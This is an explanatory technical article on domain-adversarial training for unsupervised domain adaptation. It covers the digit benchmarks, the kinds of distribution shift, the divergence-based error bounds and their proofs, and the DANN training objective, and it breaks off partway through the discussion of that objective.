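# Domain-adversarial training: learning features that a discriminator cannot trace to their domain

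## Learning with labels from one domain and none from another

Domain-adversarial training trains a neural network on one kind of data so that it also works on another. The network learns a task, such as recognising digits, from labelled examples. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess from the first network's internal features which kind of data an example came from, while training changes those features to make the guesses worse. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) proposed the method for deep networks, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) described it at greater length.

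Domain-adversarial training addresses a problem called unsupervised domain adaptation. A domain is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, so it determines how often each input occurs and what its correct label is. The learner gets labelled examples from a source domain but only unlabelled inputs from a target domain, and must produce a classifier that works on the target. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the source examples are all labelled.

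This situation is common because labels are usually much harder to get than inputs. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) gives the example of Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which annotators spent about an hour and a half per image marking what every region shows. Computer-generated street scenes are easy to produce and come with labels, but they don't look quite like real streets. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a similar problem for a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The scanner's calibration and settings affect how its images look, so a diagnostic system trained on scans from other machines may fail on them, and radiologists would have to annotate a new set.

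### Plain digits and digits over photographs

A small example will serve for most of what follows. The source is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a 28-by-28 grid of grey values with a white digit on a black background. The target is MNIST-M, which Ganin and Lempitsky made by blending MNIST digits over patches cut at random from colour photographs. At every pixel and in every colour channel they took the absolute difference between the digit image and the patch:

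$$I^{out} = |I^{digit} - I^{photo}|$$

A brownish-orange pixel in the photograph, with red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, stays the same where the digit image is black (0) and becomes blue (55, 135 and 215) where the digit image is white (255). The digit therefore appears as a negative of the photograph behind it, and the colour of a stroke can change along its length. MNIST has one grey channel and MNIST-M has three colour channels, so a network that reads both needs a common format. *Direct domain adaptation through reciprocal linear transformations* (2021) copies each grey value into all three channels.

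People find the blended digits only slightly harder to read, but a network trained on MNIST has learned only from white strokes on a uniform background.

The experiments often use a third collection, SVHN (street-view house numbers). Netzer, Wang and colleagues presented the problem of reading digits in photographs of real scenes in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). This was much harder at the time than reading handwritten digits. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra ones, all in colour and cropped to 32 by 32 pixels.

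### Two errors and two baselines

Write $D_S$ for the source domain, $D_T$ for the target domain and $h$ for a classifier. The source error and the target error are the probabilities of a wrong answer in each:

$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_S}[h(x)\neq y], \qquad \varepsilon_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_T}[h(x)\neq y]$$

Held-out labelled source images are enough to estimate a classifier's error on the source domain. The error on the target domain is the one that matters, but it can't be measured directly from the training data because the target images have no labels. In a benchmark such as MNIST-M, target labels exist, but researchers hide them from the learner and use them only to score the result.

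An adaptation method's score is compared with those of two reference models. The source-only model trains only on labeled source data. The train-on-target model trains with the target labels, which are normally unavailable in this setting, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. With MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, Ganin and colleagues measured 52.25% accuracy for the source-only model and 95.96% for the train-on-target model, a gap of 43.71 percentage points. Adaptation methods are commonly reported by the share of this gap they close, so a method that reached 74.1% would have closed half.

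Both numbers vary between papers. Ganin and Lempitsky had earlier reported 57.49% and 98.91% for the same pair of domains, so comparing an accuracy from one paper with a baseline from another can mislead by several points. The ceiling also depends on having plenty of labelled target data. With only a few labelled target images, a model trained on both domains might beat one trained on the target alone.

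The size of the gap also depends on the direction of transfer. A source-only network trained on SVHN classifies 54.90% of MNIST digits correctly, against a ceiling of 99.42%. One trained on MNIST classifies only about 25% of SVHN digits correctly, where random guessing among ten classes would give roughly 10%. Ganin and colleagues attribute this difference to SVHN's greater diversity, which they say leads a network trained on it to learn more generally useful features.

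### The parts of the network

The classifier in this method has two parts. The feature extractor $G_f$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $f = G_f(x)$. The label predictor $G_y$ turns $f$ into ten probabilities, one for each digit. Any ordinary network can be split this way at a chosen layer.

Training needs a measure of error that responds to small changes in the network's weights. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is 0.105 if the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Counting errors doesn't work because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves every decision the same.

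Gradient descent then lowers the loss $L$ in small steps. Each step moves every weight $w$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, $w \leftarrow w - \mu\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\mu$ is the step size. With a derivative of 3 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one sweep by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. The label loss uses only source images, since only they have labels.

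The discriminator $G_d$ takes the same feature vector $f$ and outputs the probability that the image came from the target domain. Its training labels require no annotation, because we already know which dataset each image came from. For the MNIST experiments, Ganin and Lempitsky used a small discriminator with one hidden layer of 100 units. If some feature measures how colourful an image is, even this small network can separate MNIST from MNIST-M almost perfectly. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, no discriminator can do better than chance on equal numbers of images from each. Training pushes the feature extractor towards matching distributions by reversing the sign of the gradient that comes back from the discriminator.

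Features that match across domains are worth having because of a short piece of algebra. Write $S(f)$ and $T(f)$ for the probabilities of a feature vector $f$ in the source and the target. Then

$$\varepsilon_S = \sum_f S(f)\,\Pr_S[\text{wrong} \mid f], \qquad \varepsilon_T = \sum_f T(f)\,\Pr_T[\text{wrong} \mid f]$$

If $S(f) = T(f)$ for every $f$, and a given feature vector has the same probability of each label in both domains, the two sums are equal, so the accuracy on the target equals the accuracy on the source. The discriminator addresses only the first condition. The second depends on target labels, which are unavailable during training. Ganin and Lempitsky assume that it holds. Wilson and Cook add that methods of this family assume that suitable features exist and that the classes occur in similar proportions in the two domains.

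A feature extractor can match the domains perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, but such features give the label predictor no information. The label loss on the source rules out this solution, so the features have to predict labels as well as match across domains.

### How the domains can differ

Whether the second condition is reasonable depends on what has changed between the domains. In a toy version of the digit problem, every image is a 1 or a 7, the only feature is whether the digit has a long bar at the top, and the classifier labels a digit 7 if it has the bar and 1 if it doesn't.

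Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies in the two domains, but the probability of each label given the input is the same. Suppose that in both domains a digit with a bar is a 7 with probability 0.9, and a digit without one is a 7 with probability 0.2. The best rule available in either domain is to label a digit a 7 if it has a bar and not a 7 otherwise. If 80% of digits have a bar in the source and 30% do in the target, the rule's error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 12% in the source and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 17% in the target.

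That stops being true under label shift, where the classes occur in different proportions but each class looks the same as before. Suppose 90% of 7s and 20% of 1s have a bar in both domains, and 7s make up half of the source but only a tenth of the target, with 1s making up the rest. A digit with a bar is a 7 with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%, in the source, but only 0.09/0.27, or 33%, in the target, where the best guess is therefore 1. Labeling digits with a bar as 7s and the others as 1s gives 19% errors on the target, while labeling every digit as a 1 gives 10%.

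In conditional shift, the relation between features and labels differs between the domains. Suppose that half of the digits have a bar in both domains and that a digit without one is a 7 with probability 0.1. A digit with a bar is a 7 with probability 0.9 in the source but only 0.4 in the target, perhaps because the target's writers begin their 1s with a long stroke. The rule's error rises from 10% in the source to 35% in the target. Since bars are equally common in both domains, a discriminator given only this feature would score exactly 50%, and no number of unlabelled target images would reveal the change. Kouw and Loog conclude that when only the probabilities of the labels given the inputs change, adaptation is impossible without labelled target data.

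The names vary between authors. Many call this last case concept shift, but *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses that term for either a change in the labels given the inputs or a change in the inputs given the labels. Real problems can also combine several kinds of shift. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies the setting to quantum states and allows both the inputs and the labels given the inputs to differ between domains.

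The shift from MNIST to MNIST-M is close to pure covariate shift. A given image would show the same digit in either dataset, and the classes keep roughly the same proportions because the blended digits come from MNIST. But it is an extreme case, because hardly any image could belong to both datasets. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, treat a similar case separately, as one where an unknown distortion has changed the target's features relative to the source's. Covariate shift between images also doesn't guarantee covariate shift between features. If a feature extractor places blended 3s where the plain 8s lie, it creates a conditional shift.

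### Reweighting and matching means

Before adversarial methods, a standard way to handle covariate shift was to weight each source example in proportion to $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source. In the covariate-shift example above, digits with a bar get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and digits without one get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted source error is then 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.2 = 17%, which equals the target error and can be computed without target labels. For label shift, the weights apply to the classes instead, with 0.2 for 7s and 1.8 for 1s.

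*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) describes how a discriminator can provide the weights: train a simple classifier to tell the domains apart, then convert its probabilities into weights. Given equal numbers of images from each domain, the classifier would assign a digit without a bar a 78% chance of being from the target, and dividing 0.78 by 0.22 gives the weight of 3.5. The discriminator is used here only to measure the difference between the domains and does not change the features.

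Reweighting fails when the domains are far apart. If both domains follow normal distributions centred on zero and the source has variance 1, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the target's variance exceeds 2. In practice, a few source examples then get very large weights, and the classifier fits those and neglects the rest. The problem is worse for MNIST and MNIST-M, where nearly every weight would be zero because almost no plain digit has any real chance of appearing in MNIST-M. Reweighting also helps flexible models less. Kouw and Loog point out that a model that can represent the correct classifier will find it without weights, given enough source data. Work on reweighting still continues, for instance in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026).

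Other methods change the features. Subspace alignment finds the main directions along which each domain's features vary and maps the source's directions onto the target's. When Ganin and colleagues used it to adapt a classifier from MNIST to MNIST-M, accuracy rose from 52.25% to 56.90%, closing about a tenth of the gap.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. It applies a function $\phi$ to every example and measures the distance between the two domains' mean values:

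$$\mathrm{MMD} = \lVert \mathbb{E}_S[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_T[\phi(x)] \rVert$$

The choice of $\phi$ determines which differences between the domains the discrepancy can detect. Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and 3 equally often in the source and is always 2 in the target. Both means are 2, so with $\phi(x) = x$ the discrepancy is zero even though the distributions differ. Adding the square of the feature to $\phi$ reveals the difference, since the mean squares are 5 and 4. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are, allows the means of a very large set of such functions to be compared without computing each one. For suitable kernels, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

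Researchers used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in two ways. Kernel mean matching weights the source examples to make the discrepancy small, but it scales badly to large collections because it has to solve for one weight per source example. Later work, at about the same time as the first adversarial papers, trained the feature extractor itself to bring the domains' means closer together. Ganin and Lempitsky regarded matching plain means as a first-order approximation to their own approach. With MMD, the researcher sets how much each difference between the domains counts by choosing the kernel before training, whereas a discriminator learns during training which differences reveal the domain.

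## 2004–2010: measuring the gap between domains by how much classifiers can disagree

The theory behind domain-adversarial training began with the problem of detecting change in a stream of data. A factory that tests the strength of its metal beams may want to know whether the distribution of strengths has shifted, even if the number of defective beams has stayed the same. To detect such shifts, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, compared a sample from a fixed reference period with a sample of the latest measurements. This required a distance between two distributions that could be estimated from samples alone.

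Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is an obvious candidate, but it is too sensitive and impossible to estimate reliably from samples. Two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 can have a total variation of 0.2, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. Estimation fails because two samples of real numbers usually have no values in common, so the event "the number is one of those in the first sample" separates them perfectly, even if both came from the same distribution.

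Kifer and colleagues therefore compared the distributions only on a chosen collection $\mathcal{A}$ of sets, such as all intervals. Their A-distance is twice the largest difference in probability that any of these sets shows:

$$d_{\mathcal{A}}(P,P') = 2\sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}}|P(A)-P'(A)|$$

A finite sample is enough to estimate this distance if the collection isn't too rich. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the sets can pick out every possible subset. The sets "all numbers below $t$" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such set can contain the larger of two numbers without the smaller. For these sets, the guarantee that Kifer and colleagues prove implies that about 5,500 examples from each distribution are enough. With that many, the largest gap in the samples has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the true one, whatever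 the distributions are.

### What a domain classifier's error measures

In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, brought this distance to domain adaptation. A classifier that answers 0 or 1 picks out a set, namely the inputs to which it gives a 1. A class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers is therefore also a collection of sets, and the A-distance for that collection is the H-divergence:

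$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) = 2\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_{S}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{T}[h(x)=1]\right|$$

The divergence ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 for any pair of domains if $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the two constant classifiers, each of which gives every input the same label. Adding classifiers to $\mathcal{H}$ cannot decrease the divergence.

Training a classifier to tell the domains apart gives an estimate of this quantity. Take equal numbers of source and target examples and let $h(x)=1$ mean "this came from the target". The classifier makes an error when it answers 1 on a source example or 0 on a target example, so its error rate is

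$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12\left(\Pr_S[h=1]+\Pr_T[h=0]\right) = \tfrac12\left(1-\left(\Pr_T[h=1]-\Pr_S[h=1]\right)\right)$$

Rearranging shows that the gap in probabilities is $1-2\varepsilon$. The classifier with the lowest error has the largest gap, and doubling that gap gives the divergence. The result for a trained classifier is the proxy A-distance:

$$\hat d_{\mathcal{A}} = 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

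An error of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 1.6, and an error of 0 gives 2.

The measure is called a "proxy" because training rarely finds the best classifier in the class. Even for linear classifiers, finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so researchers minimise a smoother loss and hope that the error is also low. If it isn't, the proxy is smaller than the true divergence between the samples.

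A flexible classifier can cause the opposite mistake. *Domain Discrepancy Measure for Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) estimated the H-divergence between two sets of MNIST images, where the answer should be close to 0. On a scale with a maximum of 1, a linear model gave 0.12 and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, gave 0.88. The network probably memorised which set each image belonged to. Ganin and colleagues guard against this by training the domain classifier on one part of the data and measuring $\varepsilon$ on the rest.

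### Three ways to represent a word

In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tested these ideas on a program that labels each word's part of speech. The source domain was the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 labelled sentences, and the target domain was biomedical abstracts. They used a million words of unlabelled text, half from each domain, to estimate the distance between the domains under three representations of a word and its context.

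The original representation had 3 million yes-or-no features. A random projection compressed these to 200 numbers by taking randomly weighted sums. Structural correspondence learning, a method that Blitzer had developed with other colleagues, also produced 200 numbers, but it chose them using "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains. It describes every other feature by how often it occurs with the pivots. A word found only in medical text and a word found only in financial text can then have similar representations if they occur with similar pivots.

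| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Domain classifier's error | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 44.4% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 44.7% | 21.6% |

The domain classifier's error in the table comes from solving the proxy formula for $\varepsilon$. With the original features, a linear classifier could tell financial from medical text about 95% of the time. The random projection hid the domain almost as well as structural correspondence did, but it also lost the information needed for tagging, so the tagger got more than half the words wrong. These results fit the idea that features should have both a low source error and a low divergence, though three representations on one task illustrate it more than test it. Ben-David and colleagues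 proposed learning a representation that directly minimises a combination of the two, which domain-adversarial training later did.

### Where two classifiers disagree

A bound on the target error depends on how often a classifier disagrees with a good one. The H-divergence is the wrong quantity for such a bound because the inputs on which two classifiers disagree may form a set that no single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ picks out.

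Suppose the source inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the target inputs are uniform on two pieces of it, from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1. The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains the threshold rules, which give one label to every number below some $t$ and the other label to the rest.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of source below $t$ | Share of target below $t$ | Target minus source |
|---|---|---|---|
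| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The largest gap for any threshold is 0.25, so $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0.5, and the best threshold discriminator misclassifies 37.5% of the examples. But the rules with thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on everything between those values. That interval contains half of the source and none of the target, so its gap is 0.5, the largest of any interval. Kifer and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the highest value in the last column minus the lowest, here 0.25 − (−0.25).

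The HΔH-divergence makes this comparison over all pairs of classifiers:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|$$

HΔH is the set of all functions that output 1 where a particular pair of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the HΔH-divergence is 1, twice the H-divergence.

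The difference matters when a classifier is trained on the two outer pieces and then has to classify the whole interval. If the correct threshold is 0.75, a rule with its threshold at 0.25 makes no errors in training, because no training example lies between the two thresholds, but it gets half of the new inputs wrong. Half the H-divergence is only 0.25, which understates the increase in error, while half the HΔH-divergence is exactly 0.5.

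A discriminator drawn from the same class as the label predictor can therefore miss differences that affect the target error. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the designer can choose a richer one. It could consist of two copies of the label predictor followed by a small network that learns whether their outputs differ. The best discriminator of that kind gives an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence, though training may not find it. Later methods train on the disagreement between two label predictors instead of using a separate discriminator.

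### The bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used the HΔH-divergence to bound the target error of any classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda^*$$

The last term is the best joint error. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest sum of source and target error, and let $\lambda^*$ be that sum, $\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$. It is small if one classifier in the class does well in both domains.

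The proof needs only one fact. Write $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the probability that $h$ and $h'$ disagree in each domain. If $h$ gives the wrong label to an input, then either $h^*$ also gives the wrong label or $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. The error of $h$ is therefore at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. This is a triangle inequality, with rates of disagreement as the lengths of the sides, and in the target domain it gives

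$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

The rate of disagreement in the target is at most the rate in the source plus the difference between the two rates:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\left|\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)-\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\right|$$

Both $h$ and $h^*$ belong to $\mathcal{H}$, so this difference can't exceed the largest one over all pairs, which is half the HΔH-divergence:

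$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$$

In the source domain, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Substituting this gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$$

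and the last two terms add up to $\lambda^*$.

With a source error of 5%, an HΔH-divergence of 0.2 and a best joint error $\lambda^*$ of 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%. The bound is exact in the threshold example, where the source error and $\lambda^*$ are both 0 and the target error is 50%.

In the earlier example of conditional shift, only $\lambda^*$, the term that depends on target labels, reflects the shift. Bars are equally common in both domains, so the divergence is 0, but the rule "a bar means 7" has an error of 10% in the source and 35% in the target. No other rule based on the bar has a smaller sum of errors, so $\lambda^*$ is 45%. The bound on the rule's target error is therefore 55%, which is correct but not very useful.

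The same proof works when a feature extractor first turns the inputs into features. The three terms then refer to label predictors that act on those features, and all three terms, including $\lambda^*$, depend on the extractor.

### A mistake in the 2006 theorem

Ben-David and colleagues' 2006 bound used $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ instead of $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. When comparing the two rates of disagreement, they treated the set where $h$ and $h^*$ differ as if a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ picked it out. The bound still holds for threshold rules, because the gap on an interval is at most the sum of the gaps at its two ends, so $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ never exceeds $d_{\mathcal{H}}$. In the example above, both equal 0.5.

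For other classes the 2006 theorem is false. Suppose each digit is a 1 or a 7 and has two yes-or-no features, a bar at the top and a short stroke through the stem. The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains just two rules, "a bar means 7" and "a stroke means 7". In the source, half the digits have both features and half have neither. In the target, half have only the bar and half have only the stroke. The stroke rule is correct in both domains, so $\lambda^*$ is 0. The bar rule also makes no errors in the source. Each feature occurs in half the digits in both domains, so $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0. The 2006 bound on the bar rule's target error is therefore 0, but the rule gets every target digit wrong. The two rules never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, so $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is 1 and the later bound holds.

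Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, a group with largely the same members, corrected the theorem a year later in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They restated it with the HΔH-divergence and called the change "a small correction to the statement of their theorem". The 2010 paper kept the corrected form. Ganin and Lempitsky also used the corrected bound in 2014, but in a longer paper a year later, Ganin and colleagues motivated the method with the 2006 theorem, which uses $d_{\mathcal{H}}$. Lee and colleagues note that the H-divergence comes with no guarantee about learning.

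Papers also differ over the factor of 2. The convention here is the 2010 paper's, with a 2 in the definition of each divergence and a ½ in the bound. Leaving out both is equally correct. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) drops the 2 from the definition as inessential but keeps the ½ in the bound, so its printed divergence term is half the correct size. For the learner trained on the two outer pieces of the interval, that bound would put the target error at no more than 25%, but the true error is 50%.

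### The bound on real data

The divergence in the bound is a property of the two distributions, and a learner has only samples. The 2010 theorem allows for this with an extra term. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain and a class of VC dimension $d$, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the divergence between the samples replaces the true one and the right-hand side grows by

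$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They represented each review by 1,600 words and word pairs, which gives linear classifiers a VC dimension of 1,601. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews, the extra term in the bound is about 9.7, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. Modern networks have far more parameters than these linear classifiers, so nobody uses the bound to certify that a particular network will work on a particular target.

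In practice, researchers have used the theory to compare domains. Blitzer and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell clothing reviews from reviews of other products and converted the loss into a distance between 0 and 1. Books were farthest from clothing, at 0.78, followed by DVDs at 0.715, electronics at 0.447 and kitchen appliances at 0.336. Sentiment classifiers trained on the more distant products made more errors on clothing. This makes sense because a word like "heartwrenching" is praise for a novel and rarely appears in a review of a coat.

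Both papers also cover the case where some target examples are labelled. Under their approximation of the bound, once there are more than about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews, adding DVD reviews does more harm than good, however many DVD reviews are available. This threshold is the complexity of the class divided by the squared distance, $1{,}601/0.715^2$.

None of these calculations included $\lambda^*$. Estimating it requires enough target labels to measure how well classifiers do on the target, and as Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with that many labels would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed that $\lambda^*$ was negligible for product reviews, because a classifier that weights words of praise positively and words of complaint negatively should do reasonably well on any product.

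### Other losses

The HΔH-divergence applies to classifiers that are either right or wrong. Someone who predicts a house price or a temperature cares how far off the prediction is. In 2009, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the rate of disagreement with the average of any loss $L$ between two predictions and called the result the discrepancy distance:

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\mathbb{E}_S[L(h(x),h'(x))]-\mathbb{E}_T[L(h(x),h'(x))]\right|$$

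If the loss is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, this is half the HΔH-divergence.

The loss affects which differences between domains the discrepancy detects. Take the feature $x$ from the earlier MMD example, which is 1 or 3 equally often in the source and always 2 in the target, and let the predictors be the lines $h(x)=wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1. Two such predictors differ by $(w-w')x$, and $|w-w'|$ is at most 2. With the absolute difference as the loss, the discrepancy is twice the gap between the two domains' averages of $|x|$. Both averages are 2, so the discrepancy is 0. With the squared difference, it is four times the gap between the averages of $x^2$, which are 5 in the source and 4 in the target, so the discrepancy is 4. Mansour and colleagues also point out that the discrepancy can be 0 for two different distributions. This is harmless if the learner uses only predictors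 from $\mathcal{H}$ and the same loss.

They also proved a different bound. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ for the source and the target separately. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h_T^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h_S^*)+\varepsilon_S(h_S^*,h_T^*)+\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)$$

where each $\varepsilon$ now stands for an average loss. The absolute difference meets the condition. The squared difference does not, since going from 0 to 2 costs 4 in one step but only 1 + 1 in two.

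This version has an advantage when no predictor in the class is very good. In an extreme case, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a single classifier, which is wrong 20% of the time in both domains, and the discrepancy is 0. The 2010 bound counts this error three times, once in the source error and twice in $\lambda^*$, giving 60%. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 20%, the actual target error. Neither bound is always smaller, and both contain a term that depends on the target labels.

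### What unlabelled data cannot settle

These are upper bounds, so a large value doesn't prove that adaptation will fail. A better method might still succeed, particularly under covariate shift, where each input has the same correct label in both domains. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that in the worst case no method can succeed, even under covariate shift.

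Their argument for small divergences uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, assigned alternately to the source and the target, so that each domain has 1,000. In any interval, the numbers of source and target points differ by at most one, so the HΔH-divergence for threshold rules is at most 0.002. Every source point has the label 0, while the target points could either all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point belongs to both domains and so none has two different labels.

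A learner receives the same data in both worlds: source points labelled 0 and target points without labels. Suppose it labels a fraction $p$ of the target points as 1. Its error is $p$ in the world where they are all 0 and $1-p$ in the world where they are all 1, so it is at least 50% in one of the two. More data would not help, and neither would knowing both input distributions exactly. The best joint error is 0 in the first world and 0.999 in the second, and the learner cannot tell from the data which value applies.

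The alternating labels look contrived, and the 2006 paper had already argued that such cases don't occur in realistic problems, where the correct rule tends to be about as simple in the target as in the source. That assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, but it concerns the target labels and doesn't follow from covariate shift. MNIST and MNIST-M share hardly any possible images, so covariate shift puts almost no constraint on the labels of the blended digits.

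Ben-David and colleagues proved a companion result for domains that are far apart, where covariate shift and a small best joint error are not enough either. Suppose the source covers the interval from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere. The target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1, where source and target points again alternate. The best threshold rule for the source labels everything below 0.7 as 1 and everything above it as 0, so it labels every target point 0. Reweighting the source to resemble the target leaves only the source points above 0.9, which are all labeled 1, so the new rule labels every target point 1. Reweighting therefore lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the true target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. The best joint error is at most about 0.2 in either case, and narrower intervals can make it as small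 as one likes.

The 2010 bound implies that if the divergence and $\lambda^*$ are both small, a learner with low source error will do well on the target domain even if it ignores the target data. Covariate shift is unnecessary in that case, and it can't make up for the absence of either condition. This is a difficulty for domain-adversarial training because the discriminator measures only the divergence. No amount of unlabelled data can establish that $\lambda^*$ is small, and training the feature extractor can increase it, from 0 to 1 in an example by Zhao and colleagues.

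## 2014–2016: gradient reversal and the domain-adversarial network

Two groups published domain-adversarial training within three months of each other. In September 2014 Ganin and Lempitsky, at the Skolkovo Institute near Moscow, released a version for deep image networks. They justified the method by assuming covariate shift. They added the argument from the HΔH-divergence in a later version of the paper, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2015.

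In December 2014 Hana Ajakan and four colleagues at two Quebec universities presented a smaller network, with one hidden layer, at a workshop. They started from the H-divergence and designed the network so that training would reduce that divergence. Their report named it the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. The two groups then combined their work, and Ganin and seven colleagues published the joint paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2016.

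### The objective and its saddle point

The discriminator's loss has the same form as the label predictor's. Let $d$ be 0 for a source example and 1 for a target example, and let $G_d(f)$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to "target". The domain loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct domain:

$$L_d = -d\,\log G_d(f) - (1-d)\,\log\left(1-G_d(f)\right)$$

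Write $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the weights of the feature extractor, the label predictor and the discriminator. With $n$ labelled source examples and $n'$ unlabelled target examples, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = \frac1n\sum_{\text{source}} L_y \;-\; \lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}} L_d + \frac1{n'}\sum_{\text{target}} L_d\right)$$

The label loss $L_y$ applies only to source examples, and $\lambda$ weights the domain loss. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the best joint error $\lambda^*$.

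Training looks for weights $\hat\theta_f$, $\hat\theta_y$ and $\hat\theta_d$ at which no change to the discriminator alone can raise $E$ and no change to the other two parts can lower it. For every choice of $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$,

$$E(\hat\theta_f,\hat\theta_y,\theta_d)\;\le\;E(\hat\theta_f,\hat\theta_y,\hat\theta_d)\;\le\;E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\hat\theta_d)$$

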